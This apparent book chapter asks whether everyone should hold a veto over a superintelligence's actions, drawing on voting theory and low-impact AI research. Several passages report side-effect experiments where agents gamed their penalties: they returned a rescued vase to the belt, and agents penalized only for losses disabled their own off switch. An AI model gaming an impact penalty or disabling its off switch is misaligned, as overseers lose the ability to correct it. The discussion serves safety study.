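Piazolo and Vanberg (2024), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, study a bluff that works because only the responders know how much they want a deal. A proposer has one unit of money and two chances to win the votes of two responders, each of whom may be keen on the deal or reluctant. Votes are public. Suppose the status quo is worth 0.1 to a keen responder and 0.4 to a reluctant one. If everyone must agree, a responder who votes no the first time looks reluctant, so the proposer has to offer 0.4 in the second round instead of the 0.1 that would be enough for a responder who looked keen. Even keen responders therefore gain by voting no, provided the talks don't collapse first. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one of the two and can drop a responder who looks reluctant, so the bluff backfires.

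Laboratory results mostly fit these models. In 2015 Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg had groups of three and seven people divide money under majority rule or unanimity. First proposals failed more often under unanimity and in the larger groups, because more people had to agree and many turned down anything less than an equal share. An experiment by Miller and colleagues in 2018 supported the idea that people with a better fallback gain from it when everyone must agree but can be left out of the deal under majority rule.

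Unanimity does better when a group can gain by waiting. If the sum to divide rises and falls over time, a proposer under majority rule may buy just enough votes to pass a poor deal early, while a group that needs everyone's agreement will hold out for a larger sum. Agranov and colleagues found experimental support for this in 2020. This might justify giving people a veto over a plan that an AI is likely to improve next year, but it is a poor reason to delay a malaria cure that already works.

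### What billions of people could copy

The most obvious advantage of these bodies is that they have few members, which a universal individual veto rules out by definition. Humanity could appoint a few hundred delegates, as Polish districts did and modern states do, to filter out careless objections, but then a person whose delegate voted yes would have no veto. Delegates also have careers and constituents to think about, which discourages them from objecting frivolously. Private citizens lack these restraints, so they could easily object more often than ambassadors do.

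Repeated dealings would be hard to recreate among everyone in the world. Hungary will need something from Germany next month, but a Norwegian who blocks a mosquito release may never need anything from a village in Uganda. Publishing objectors' names would put a different kind of pressure on them. With one objector per million people, about 8,200 people would face the anger of everyone else, and some would give in out of fear. The people with the least power to resist, whom a veto is supposed to protect most, would presumably give in first. A secret ballot would protect them, but it would also remove the pressure on every other objector.

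The risk of bribery that worried Hamilton grows with the number of veto-holders. Russia had to find one willing deputy among about 200. With 8.2 billion veto-holders, somebody would always sell an objection cheaply, and a government that disliked a plan could ask one of its own citizens to veto it.

Letting the willing parties go ahead without the others helped most in these cases. Nine states adopted the US Constitution, 66 countries signed an e-commerce agreement, and supporters of the nuclear test ban took it from the Conference on Disarmament to the UN General Assembly. A superintelligence could likewise give a vaccine only to people who agree to it. A gene drive in mosquitoes is harder to confine, because nobody knows how to keep the mosquitoes away from people who object. The Slaughter oil field had a similar problem, and keeping one party's oil from flowing to the next took hundreds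 of wells.

The remaining option is to make objecting harder, which an AI could do for any number of people by requiring a day of study, a written reason or a deposit. If this deterred 99.9 percent of the 8,200 objectors, about eight would remain on average, and the chance that none did would be roughly one in 3,600. For an even chance that nobody objected, the requirement would have to deter all but one objector in 12,000. A day of study wouldn't stop Gregg, who has waited all his life to see the heretics punished, but it might well stop a farmer who can't afford to lose a day's work.

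## How a veto favours the existing state of affairs

If everyone in the world had held a veto in 1967, when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox, one person could have kept the disease in circulation. Smallpox now survives only in two laboratories, and the same veto would let one person keep it from coming back. The results are opposite only because the default has changed. Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California, called the status quo "the only solution that cannot be vetoed", which Munger and Vanberg (2021) use as the epigraph to *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*.

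### Equal voters, unequal options

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved a theorem that describes this asymmetry exactly. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, restate it by writing each person's vote as 1 for a change and −1 for the default. A voting rule *f* takes the whole list of votes, *v*, and returns 1 if the change wins, −1 if the default wins and 0 for a tie. May's conditions, in their version, are these:

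- The rule gives a result for every possible list of votes.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who cast which vote.
- Neutrality: if everyone switches sides, the result switches too, so *f*(−*v*) = −*f*(*v*).
- If some people switch to an option and nobody leaves it, the result never moves against that option.
- If there is a tie, one person switching sides breaks it.

Simple majority rule is the only rule that meets all five. A universal veto, for which *f* is 1 if every vote is 1 and −1 otherwise, meets all of them except neutrality. Suppose two people want a change and a third doesn't, so the default wins. If all three switch sides, neutrality requires the change to win, but the default wins again because two people now oppose the change.

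With five voters there are 32 possible lists of votes. Majority rule treats the two options alike in all 32, a two-thirds rule does so in 12, and a universal veto does so only in the 2 where all five people agree. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* describes rules without this neutrality as having a ranking of the options built into them. Under a universal veto, that ranking puts the default first.

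The weaker form of the veto, which treats silence as consent, is slightly biased towards change, because a proposal that one person wants and nobody else cares about will pass. But a single objector can still block a proposal, however many people support it.

If the rule also required unanimity for keeping things as they are, neither option would win unless everybody agreed. Goodin and List show that no rule can let a minority block either option, treat the options alike and also produce a winner whenever one option has more votes than the other. A club that can postpone choosing its colours might tolerate a deadlock. Deadlock doesn't help with malaria, because mosquitoes keep spreading the disease until somebody stops them.

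Munger and Vanberg distinguish the complaint that a veto favours the default option from the complaint that it favours some people. Anonymity guarantees that everyone's veto has the same force, but the veto is more useful to those who like the default. The United States had about 5.3 million inhabitants in 1800, and nearly 900,000 of them were slaves. If every inhabitant had held a veto, a slave could have blocked a law that made slavery harsher but could not have ended slavery, because a single slaveholder could have vetoed abolition.

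### Protecting the unwilling

The case for unanimity comes from people who worried about how governments treat dissenters. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that parliament vote on each item of spending together with the tax to pay for it, and that nearly everyone have to agree. A tax that passes this test takes money almost entirely from people who think the spending is worth it.

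Buchanan and Tullock (1962) generalised the idea in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*. They consider a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. That person expects two kinds of cost. External costs are the harms that other people's choices impose. They fall as more people have to agree to a decision, and reach zero when everyone has to, because anyone can then refuse a decision that would harm them. Decision costs, such as time spent haggling, rise as more people have to agree. The best rule minimises the total. Without decision costs, that rule would always be unanimity. They see majority rule as only one of many practical compromises, which people might all agree in advance to use for certain decisions.

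Buchanan and Tullock did consider harm that comes from leaving things alone. In their example, a factory's smoke dirties the air around nearby houses. Their solution is a bargain of the kind Coase described, in which the residents buy the factory or pay its owners to install cleaner equipment. If no such deal is possible even when bargaining is free, they conclude that the externality is "only apparent and not real".

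This solution makes the residents pay for clean air because the default lets the factory emit smoke. If the default were clean air, the owner would have to pay the residents. A family with no savings might want clean air for an asthmatic child more than anything else and still be unable to outbid the factory. The harm to the family would then count as merely apparent because the family is poor.

The political scientist Douglas Rae thought the ideal of unanimous consent was incoherent. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975), he argued that a government's inaction is as much a policy as its action. If one person wants a law and another doesn't, one of them will live under a policy they reject, whatever the voting rule. Under a unanimity rule, that person is always the one who wanted the law. In Rae's example, the rule lets someone keep a twenty-seventh fur coat even when selling it would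 feed another person's sick child.

Changing the default changes who can be overruled. Wicksell's rule required agreement to continue spending as well as to begin it, so its default was no spending. Rae mentions that Earl Landgrebe, an Indiana congressman, claimed to have voted against every nonmilitary appropriation in one two-year Congress. Under a strict version of Wicksell's rule, Landgrebe alone could have closed the schools and hospitals that depended on that money. John Calhoun, a South Carolina politician, wanted every major interest to have a veto. On Rae's reading, he wanted it to work against existing laws too because he was already unhappy with federal tariffs.

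Tullock (1975), in *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*, argued that markets are close to Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. A trade with no side effects leaves both parties better off and harms nobody, and Tullock thought that most trades have only trivial side effects. He also drew on work by the economists Harold Hochman and James Rodgers on transfers to the poor that the rich would accept. He added that most redistribution in modern democracies moves money within the middle class, and that fairly little goes from the rich to the poor.

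The last point is a fair reason not to assume that majorities look after the worst off. But a world can be Pareto optimal and still contain both the 27 coats and the hungry child, since somebody would have to give up a coat to feed the child. Malaria is also a poor fit for Tullock's picture of markets, because a mosquito that bites an infected man and then his neighbour's daughter produces a nontrivial side effect that neither family agreed to.

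### How often people get what they don't want

*Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae, 1969) compares voting rules by counting two kinds of disappointment: wanting a change that fails, and opposing a change that passes. Suppose five people each have an even chance of favouring any given change, independently of one another.

Under unanimity, a person who favours a change gets it only if the other four favour it too, which happens one time in 16. The person wants a change and fails to get it ½ × 15/16 = 15/32 of the time, or about 47 percent. Nobody suffers an unwanted change. Under majority rule, a supporter loses if at most one of the other four agrees, and an opponent loses if at least three of them favour the change. Each of these has a probability of ½ × 5/16, for a total of 10/32, or about 31 percent.

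| Votes needed for a change | Wanted a change, didn't get it | Got an unwanted change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15/32 | 47% |
| 2 | 1/32 | 11/32 | 38% |
| 3 (majority) | 5/32 | 5/32 | 31% |
| 4 | 11/32 | 1/32 | 38% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 15/32 | 0 | 47% |

Rae's own formulas leave out the case in which all five people oppose the change, and this omission raises the totals slightly. By this measure, letting any one person block a change is exactly as bad as letting any one person impose it.

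The equal odds imply that people want a change as often as they want to prevent one. That assumption might suit a committee with no idea what proposals it will receive, but, like Kirsch's model, it is unfair to a benevolent AI. If each of the five people favours a change nine times out of ten, a given person is disappointed 31 percent of the time under unanimity and 10 percent under majority rule. If each favours a change one time in ten, the figure is about 10 percent under both rules, so the veto does least damage when most proposals are bad.

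The assumption of independence matters more for a large population. If 8.2 billion people each chose how to vote by tossing a coin, they would split almost evenly, and majority rule would disappoint each person 49.9996 percent of the time, hardly better than 50 percent under unanimity. But opinions cluster, and if 90 percent of people want to be rid of malaria, a majority vote disappoints the other 10 percent, while a veto disappoints the 90 percent.

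Rae also treats the two disappointments as equally bad, though he recognises that a conservative might give more weight to an unwanted change. Comparing unanimity with a rule that requires all but one person to agree shows how much more weight would justify it. The results differ only when exactly one person objects, in which case unanimity spares that person and disappoints everyone else. In a group of five, somebody who doesn't know which person they will be is four times as likely to be disappointed as to be spared. They should prefer unanimity only if an unwanted change is more than four times as bad as missing out on a wanted one. For 8.2 billion people, it must be about 8.2 billion times as bad. This result assumes only that everyone is equally likely to be the objector, so it doesn't require even odds.

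A ratio that large is possible. Fifty years of life is about 8 billion times as long as a fifth of a second, so one person's death could outweigh a tiny convenience for everybody else. The Norwegian's dislike of losing a mosquito species can't outweigh the 610,000 deaths malaria causes each year. Followers of Scanlon would refuse to add losses together like this, but would reach the same answer about the Norwegian.

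### Good reasons for keeping things as they are

Some defaults deserve protection. Goodin and List give the example of a criminal trial, in which the accused goes free unless the prosecution proves its case. Most people accept this bias because they think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

Stability is valuable in itself. Munger and Vanberg cite an argument by Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan that rules give people information about what others will do, and that changing a rule destroys some of it. If a superintelligence rearranged the economy every month, nobody could sensibly train for a career or take out a mortgage, even if each rearrangement was an improvement. Settled expectations are a reason to make changes rare and announce them early, but not a reason to preserve malaria, because hardly anyone's plans depend on it continuing.

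Rights give a firmer reason to let one person's refusal block an action. A woman who refuses to let an AI take one of her kidneys doesn't need to show that most people agree with her, and her refusal should count even if the kidney would save somebody. But she has a special claim over her own kidney. A universal veto also lets her block a stranger's kidney operation, and a defence based on rights would have to explain why she should have that power.

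The best reason for caution about a gene drive is that the insects may be impossible to recall once released, whereas a postponed release can still go ahead later. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a year of study would reveal whether it would. Waiting that year then has a 99 percent chance of needlessly losing 610,000 lives and a 1 percent chance of preventing the disaster. It saves lives on average if the disaster would kill more than about 60 million people beyond the number the release would save.

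The reason for waiting disappears once the study is finished, but the veto remains. Somebody could block the release this year because the evidence was incomplete, and next year out of habit. Waiting also can't be undone for the people who die in the meantime.

Yudkowsky argues more carefully that "no" should carry more weight than "yes". Suppose an AI predicts, with 80 percent confidence, that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That prediction would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake. A single veto fits this reasoning because it removes one plan and leaves the rest. But when billions of people veto everything, they steer humanity into the default future, which is the only one that needs nobody's permission.

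Buchanan instead argued that critics who want to change the status quo without everybody's agreement need some other standard for deciding which changes are legitimate, and he doubted that anyone could supply one without imposing their own values. Munger and Vanberg rightly consider this a serious challenge, but the status quo also fails Buchanan's test, since nobody asked the people with malaria to agree to it. Buchanan also thought that outside experts couldn't know whether a change would benefit somebody unless that person consented. This is a strong objection to relying on an economist's guess, but it is weaker when an AI can predict people's choices almost perfectly.

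### A test for mere attachment

People tend to prefer what they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and others with a cheaper but less reliable one. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of the customers with the reliable supply and 58 percent of those with the unreliable supply chose to keep what they had. Only 6 percent of each group chose the other group's arrangement.

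The philosophers Bostrom and Ord propose a test for when this preference is a mistake. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce some quantity, they should explain why the present amount is the best one. They may have a good explanation, such as that evolution settled on the right amount, that the change itself would be expensive, or that the risks outweigh the likely gains.

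Someone who opposes reducing the number of malarial mosquitoes would presumably not want more of them either. Ali Tapsoba's worry about unpredictable effects on the environment is an acceptable answer under the test because it gives a reason to expect harm from a change, whereas "We have always had mosquitoes here" gives no such reason.

A second version of the test makes it harder to hide behind risk. Adapted to malaria, it goes like this:

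1. A new species of mosquito arrives and threatens to double the number of deaths.
2. An AI can keep deaths at their present level by wiping out the old species with a gene drive. Should it?
3. Years later, the new species dies out by itself, and malaria begins to vanish. Should the AI bring back the old mosquitoes to restore the usual number of deaths?

Most people would approve the release and oppose bringing the mosquitoes back, but the result is the same as if the AI had released the gene drive today. Anyone who accepts the release in step 2 accepts its ecological risk to save about 610,000 lives a year, and a release today involves the same trade-off.

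The Norwegian who thinks it is always wrong to exterminate a species would refuse the release in step 2, and so passes the test. Bostrom and Ord say that their test covers only judgements about consequences, so it doesn't apply to Burkina Faso's claim to decide for itself, which isn't about the right number of mosquitoes. They also accept that growing fond of what one has isn't always irrational. The test can therefore show that some objections are mistakes, but not that the rest are right. Under a universal veto, an objection blocks the release whether or not the test identifies it as a mistake.

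### Should the past judge the future?

Yudkowsky asked in 2004 whether an AI's programmers should look at the future it would create before switching it on. They might spot a disaster, but he also asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" His example is the abolitionists of 1800, whose disgust at interracial marriage might have made them question abolition itself. He suggests that other Americans of the time would have been horrified that federal law had overruled the white voters of each state.

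In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. He saw risks both in having such a judge and in not having one. A universal veto would give that role to all 8.2 billion people, however tolerant they are, and they would judge every large action instead of the outcome as a whole.

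People born later would also get a veto, but they would inherit a world shaped by earlier vetoes and need everyone's agreement to change it. The philosopher William Godwin asked in the 1790s why a contract his father made before he was born should bind him. Buchanan admitted in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, that his theory of government by agreement applied only to a community whose members live forever.

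A defender can reply that the veto would restrain only the AI. Human beings could still abolish slavery, extend the vote and change their minds about marriage by the usual methods, so the people of 1800 wouldn't be trapped. This is a good reply, though its strength depends partly on what the world would be like with an idle superintelligence in it. But the usual methods involve overruling people. The amendment that abolished slavery in the United States took effect in December 1865, once three-quarters of the states had ratified it, although Mississippi's legislature didn't vote to ratify it until 1995.

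## What counts as a superintelligence doing nothing

A universal veto lets inaction go ahead without anyone's consent, so the rule can't work until someone defines inaction. Human inaction is easy to picture as sitting still, but a superintelligence that runs power stations and answers a billion questions a day has no equivalent state.

The possible definitions come apart in four cases:

- The cure: the AI works out how to build a mosquito that would end malaria, and keeps the design to itself.
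- The water: for ten years the AI has sent constant instructions to the pumps that supply a region, and the towns there have closed their own waterworks. It stops.
- The asteroid: an asteroid is heading for Earth. A spacecraft that the AI built will push it off course if the AI sends any message at all by a certain date. The AI stays silent.
- The answer: a journalist asks whether a minister took a bribe. The AI knows that the minister did and says so, and the government falls.

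Suppose also that nobody else could have found the cure or deflected the asteroid.

### Counting the ways an agent could have behaved

In *The Act Itself* (1995), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave a physical definition of doing nothing. An agent did nothing to bring about a result if most of the other things the agent could have done at the time would also have led to it. A man who watches a car roll off a cliff lets it fall, because it would still have fallen if he had sung, danced or walked away. If he had pushed the car off, he would have made it fall, because almost any other movement would have left it where it was.

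Applied to an AI, Bennett's definition compares possible outputs instead of possible ways of moving. Hardly any string of characters contains a workable mosquito design, so an AI that withholds the cure counts as doing nothing about malaria. Answering the journalist counts as an action, since most strings would have told them nothing. In the asteroid case, almost any output would have started the engine, so staying silent counts as an action. Bennett accepted results like this. In one of his examples, a man sits in a sealed room full of metallic dust, which will settle and close an electric circuit if he keeps still. Any movement would prevent that, so by Bennett's definition the man closes the circuit by sitting there.

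In the water case, the towns lose their water whenever the AI stops the pumps, but whether stopping them counts as an action depends on how engineers built them. These pumps run only while the AI sends correct instructions. Nearly every other output would stop them, so stopping them counts as doing nothing. If the pumps ran by themselves until they received a shutdown code, stopping them would take one rare message and would count as an action.

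*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) rejects a related baseline, the result an agent would get by acting at random, because of a similar weakness. Random actions would barely change the world in the building game Minecraft, but they could do enormous damage elsewhere.

"Most" also depends on how you measure the options. Suppose a cage of modified mosquitoes opens when the AI broadcasts on any wavelength below 4 metres, and its transmitter covers wavelengths from 1 to 10 metres. A third of that range opens the cage, so by wavelength, opening it counts as an action. But the same transmitter covers frequencies from 30 to 300 megahertz, and any frequency above 75 megahertz opens the cage. That is 83 percent of the range, so by frequency, opening the cage counts as doing nothing.

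### A world without superintelligence

davidad's proposal to allow only Pareto improvements needs a baseline, and in a comment davidad named it as "no superintelligence". He was answering Cederborg's worry that fanatics could bargain for the torture of heretics. Torture fails his test because the heretics would be worse off than if there were no superintelligence.

By this definition, the AI would be doing nothing when the world goes as it would have gone without an AI. Withholding the cure and ignoring the asteroid would both count as doing nothing. Stopping the water would be an action, because the towns would have kept their waterworks without the AI. Answering the journalist would also be an action, because the government would have survived without the AI.

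Marklund and colleagues have a formal version. Their model has rules for how the world changes after each thing an agent might do, and a separate rule for how it changes when nobody deploys the agent. The baseline value is what people can expect under the separate rule, starting from the day the agent becomes available:

V = E[ *r*(*s*₁) + *γr*(*s*₂) + *γ*²*r*(*s*₃) + … ]

Here *r* is a score for how good each later state of the world is, *γ* is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the distant future, and E means the average over everything that might happen.

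A world without the AI can be defined in several ways. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein measured an AI's effects against a world in which nobody ever successfully turns it on. They imagined a start signal that might be interrupted, and compared what is likely if it arrives with what is likely if it doesn't. Even if the signal doesn't arrive, the company has still spent the money and built the machine. They also noted that one might prefer to ask what the signal causes instead of what its arrival is evidence for. The two can differ because an AI's failure to start might also be evidence of war or bankruptcy.

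davidad's own writing contains two versions. The comment removes superintelligence altogether, while *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* describes a status quo in which no powerful AI takes any action. That leaves room for a world full of idle machines, where people might save less for old age or give up medical research because they expected the machines to start work at any moment.

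Rival developers cause a bigger problem. If one company had decided not to build a superintelligence, another might have built one a year later. A realistic forecast would include the rival's AI, and if that AI was likely to kill everyone, almost any plan would improve on the forecast. davidad's "no superintelligence" standard also leaves out the rivals, which makes it fairer, but it doesn't predict what would really have happened.

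A low baseline is dangerous for people whom others dislike. Cederborg describes Bob, who thinks that half of humanity are heretics and wants them hurt, and Dave, an altruist who cares about the average quality of life. The only plans that both prefer to the baseline make heretics' lives much worse and everyone else's much better. The worse the world would be without superintelligence, the more suffering such a plan can contain before Dave objects.

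An AI that had to stay close to a forecast might also force the forecast to come true. If it predicted that a man would take the bus on Tuesday and he decided to walk, it could get closer to the forecast by pushing him onto the bus. davidad recognises this incentive and proposes making the AI deeply uncertain about what people will decide, without even a settled probability for each choice. The best way for it to stay close to whatever they would have done is then to leave them alone.

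### The world as it was at the start

A designer could avoid forecasting altogether by comparing the world with a snapshot taken when the AI started. Researchers have tried this in small experiments on side effects, the damage a machine does while carrying out some other task. The agent loses points in proportion to the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state:

reward = *r* − *β* × *d*

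Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the distance from the baseline, and *β* sets how much the distance matters.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several baselines on grids a few squares wide. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal while a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the person ate the sushi, the world could never return to its starting state. With a snapshot of the starting state as the baseline, agents trained under two of the three distance measures took the dish off the belt. Under the third, the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

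If doing nothing means preserving the starting state, a superintelligence that did nothing would have to keep everyone alive forever and prevent all births. By this definition, all four cases count as actions, because the malaria deaths, the dry taps, the asteroid impact and the fall of the government all change the starting state. But keeping the world unchanged takes constant work, so hardly anyone would call it doing nothing.

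The snapshot can also make an AI look better than it is. One of Marklund and colleagues' examples is a 48-by-48 grid in which one square is the best state of the world, another is the worst, and people gradually move the world towards the best. If the world stayed as it was when the agent became available, its value would be about 4.1. Without the agent, people would keep improving the world, and its value would be about 7.8. An agent that delivered a value of 6 would beat the snapshot, even though people would have done better without it.

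### Switching the AI off

Another approach is to treat doing nothing as being switched off. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent has a special action with the same effect as being off for one step. Their inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken only this action since starting its task.

The sushi is safe under this baseline, because the person would have eaten it anyway. The baseline caused a problem in a different test, where a belt carried a vase towards a drop and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it whole counted as a departure from the baseline and lost the agent points at every moment. Under most of the distance measures, agents learned to remove the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt. A medical AI with the same penalty would have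 a reason to cure a man of malaria and then let him die, because he would have died if the AI had done nothing.

The stepwise baseline fixes this by comparing the result of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped only that action. The agent loses points for each change once, when it makes the change, so it gains nothing by undoing it later. With this baseline, the agents left the vase off the belt. Delayed harm needs an extra calculation. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break in the baseline too. The researchers therefore compare two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one after it puts the vase on the belt, where the vase breaks, and one after it skips that action, where the vase stays whole.

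*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it guarantees that the agent isn't penalized for not acting. That is harmless for a robot crossing a grid, but it means an AI that stops a region's water isn't penalized either. Stopping the water counts as doing nothing, whether the AI goes silent for good or skips each instruction as it falls due. So do withholding the cure and ignoring the asteroid. Answering the journalist counts as an action, and so does each instruction that keeps the pumps running. Under a universal veto, a stranger could therefore cut off the region's water by objecting to the next instruction.

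A baseline also needs a measure of distance, because any action by a superintelligence will change the world a little. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability:

*d* = average over all states *s* of max(*R*(baseline, *s*) − *R*(now, *s*), 0)

*R*(*x*, *s*) is close to 1 if the agent could get from *x* to *s* quickly, and 0 if it could never get there. The measure counts lost possibilities but not new ones. Exterminating a mosquito species would therefore carry a high penalty, because the agent could never reach a state that contained the species. Keeping a colony in captivity would lower the penalty.

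Attainable utility preservation, a later method, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. A designer can choose whether to penalize gains in ability as well as losses. In a test that used the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. But penalizing every change also makes it harder for an agent to do good.

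*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation and adjusts the penalty's strength as the agent works, with mathematical guarantees on how often the agent breaks the limits. This helps settle how cautious an agent should be, which is a separate question from what to compare its behaviour with. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concluded that many problems remain even in defining low impact, let alone in building low-impact agents.

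### Crossing a person's boundary

Some researchers propose protecting individuals instead of comparing whole worlds. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* suggests treating each person as having a boundary, like a cell's membrane, and defining safety largely as keeping that boundary intact. A veto based on this idea would apply only when the AI crossed somebody's boundary.

In a comment on that essay, davidad gave a definition. Take a model in which the outside world affects a person only through the usual channels, such as the senses. An AI pierces the person's boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse, compared with the best model that lets influences cross in any way at all. davidad then judged a list of cases:

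- Speaking to someone and distracting them probably doesn't pierce the boundary, though a sound that caused damage would.
- Destroying all of someone's food sources almost surely doesn't.
- Enclosing someone's house in concrete probably does, because people can normally walk out into the street. More concrete around somebody who is already effectively a prisoner doesn't.
- Showing someone an advertisement might, and davidad calls this a weak point of the whole approach.

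davidad was certain about withholding a cure from a dying person: "Omission of beneficial actions is not a counterfactual impact." The same reasoning applies to the asteroid. Stopping the water is almost certainly not a crossing, because it resembles destroying someone's food. Answering a journalist truthfully is ordinary speech.

Whether an omission has a counterfactual impact depends on what one compares it with, and davidad's remark about omissions doesn't include a baseline. Compared with a world in which the AI hands over the cure, withholding it makes a very large difference to the patient. davidad must be comparing it with a world in which the AI does nothing for the patient, so we can't use the remark to define doing nothing. A commenter asked whether davidad would say the same about a disease that was itself about to break through the boundary. The answer seems to be yes by davidad's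 wording, since a parasite would do the piercing and the AI would merely fail to stop it.

This account handles malaria better than the others, because releasing the mosquitoes probably crosses nobody's boundary and so nobody could veto it. But the AI could starve a village without crossing a boundary, which is why davidad wants to add positive duties such as providing clean water and food. Another commenter imagined an AI that wanted to hurt a man called Steve. Without crossing his boundary, it could create minds that Steve would care about and torment them without telling him.

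davidad also suggested forbidding autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people, since a superintelligence might persuade them of anything. The journalist would then get no answer, although the answer breaches no boundary. davidad thinks the likeliest way for his wider plan to fail is that the AI does nothing. Even so, he expects that engineers could specify some valuable jobs, such as installing solar panels without harming animals, in enough detail for the AI to do them.

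### When people come to depend on the AI

| Definition of doing nothing | Withholding the cure | Stopping the water | Ignoring the asteroid | Answering truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most other behaviour would have had the same result | Nothing | Nothing | Action | Action |
| The world goes as it would with no superintelligence | Nothing | Action | Nothing | Action |
| The world stays as it was at the start | Action | Action | Action | Action |
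| The AI is off from now on, or for the next step | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Action |
| The AI crosses nobody's boundary | Nothing | Almost surely nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing |

The water case is the most worrying for anyone who wants a veto as protection, because the AI caused the towns' dependence on it. If it had stopped running the pumps on its first day, the towns would have reopened their waterworks. Ten years later, stopping would be a disaster because the old pipes have rusted and the engineers have retired.

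Suppose people's wellbeing would have stayed at 100 without a superintelligence and rises to 150 with one. As they forget how to run things themselves, the level they would fall to if the AI stopped drops by 2 a year, from 100 to 60 after two decades. At that point, an AI that cut their wellbeing from 150 to 70 would still leave them better off than if it were switched off, though far below the 100 they would have had if nobody had built it. Anyone who controlled the AI could therefore get people to accept harsher and harsher terms by encouraging them to rely on it.

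Dependence on an agent can arise within seconds. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so when its actions are compared with doing nothing, it isn't penalized for spilling coffee all over the seats. They suggest a better baseline for this case, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that works for every task.

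One alternative is for the agent to let a human make every decision, a baseline that the researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed in 2021 and that Marklund and colleagues mention. This works for a driver who can take the wheel, but less well in a town where nobody remembers how to run the pumps. davidad would limit dependence on an AI by giving it bounded tasks and a shutdown timer, so that people know in advance when it will stop. A timer works for building a dam but is harder to use for a service that people need every day.

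The "no superintelligence" baseline doesn't drop as people become dependent, but it gets harder to work out. After fifty years, no human could say with confidence what the world would have been like without the superintelligence, though the superintelligence might make a good guess. Many of the people then alive would also owe their existence to the AI, because their parents met at a school it built or survived a disease it cured. These people don't exist in the comparison world, so they can't be worse off than they would have been in it. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Unless the designers add another standard, the AI could treat these people badly without making them worse off by this measure.

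### One action or a thousand

A veto over actions also requires a way to count them. In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who flips a switch, turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson thought the man had performed one action, which people could describe in several ways. Alvin Goldman later argued that the man had performed several. An AI that sends a signal might open a cage, end malaria and wipe out a species. If these are separate actions, the Norwegian who dislikes losing a species could veto the extinction and consent to ending malaria, although one signal does both.

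Splitting a plan into steps can make it easier to block. Suppose a plan has a 99.9 percent chance of passing without a veto. If the AI must instead ask about a thousand steps separately, and each independently has that same chance, the chance that all of them pass is 37 percent. A veto halfway through may also be worse than one at the start. For example, a surgeon who needs new permission for every step could be forbidden to close a wound after opening it.

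A plan can also escape the veto if it is split into small steps. Nobody wants to vote on every email an AI sends, so a practical rule would exempt trivial actions. Suppose the rule exempts any action that raises each person's risk of death by no more than one in a billion. Among 8.2 billion people, an action at that limit causes about eight deaths on average. A plan split into a thousand such actions would cause about 8,200 deaths without ever going to a vote.

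Bundling gives more control to whoever writes the proposal. The Polish parliament bundled the laws of a session, but a superintelligence's designers could go further and ask for consent only once, to a policy of running the world well. In the formal model that Marklund and colleagues use, a policy is a rule that assigns a behaviour to every possible history, so a single choice determines everything the AI ever does. If everyone approved the policy, nobody could veto anything the AI did afterwards, but a single objection would stop the AI from doing anything, even bringing one person a glass of water.

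Inactions are also hard to count. An AI that keeps a cure secret for ten years might be making one decision, 3,650 daily decisions, or none. If a rule requires consent only for actions, no one has to choose among these counts, so inaction is both less restricted and easier to administer than action.

### How far the line is arbitrary

Some of the uncertainty is ordinary vagueness. One participant in the discussion of davidad's list pointed out that an AI can't achieve anything without butterfly effects, small disturbances that grow and change the future in ways nobody intended. No behaviour leaves the world exactly as it would have been, so a designer has to allow some tolerance. Marklund and colleagues supply a scale that could help. It runs from the value of the world without the agent down to "orthogonal value", the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want. In their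 grid example, those values are 7.8 and 0, so a designer could ignore any loss smaller than 1 percent of that range and accept any value above about 7.72. The cut-off could just as well be half a percent or 2 percent, but most laws contain similarly arbitrary numbers and still work.

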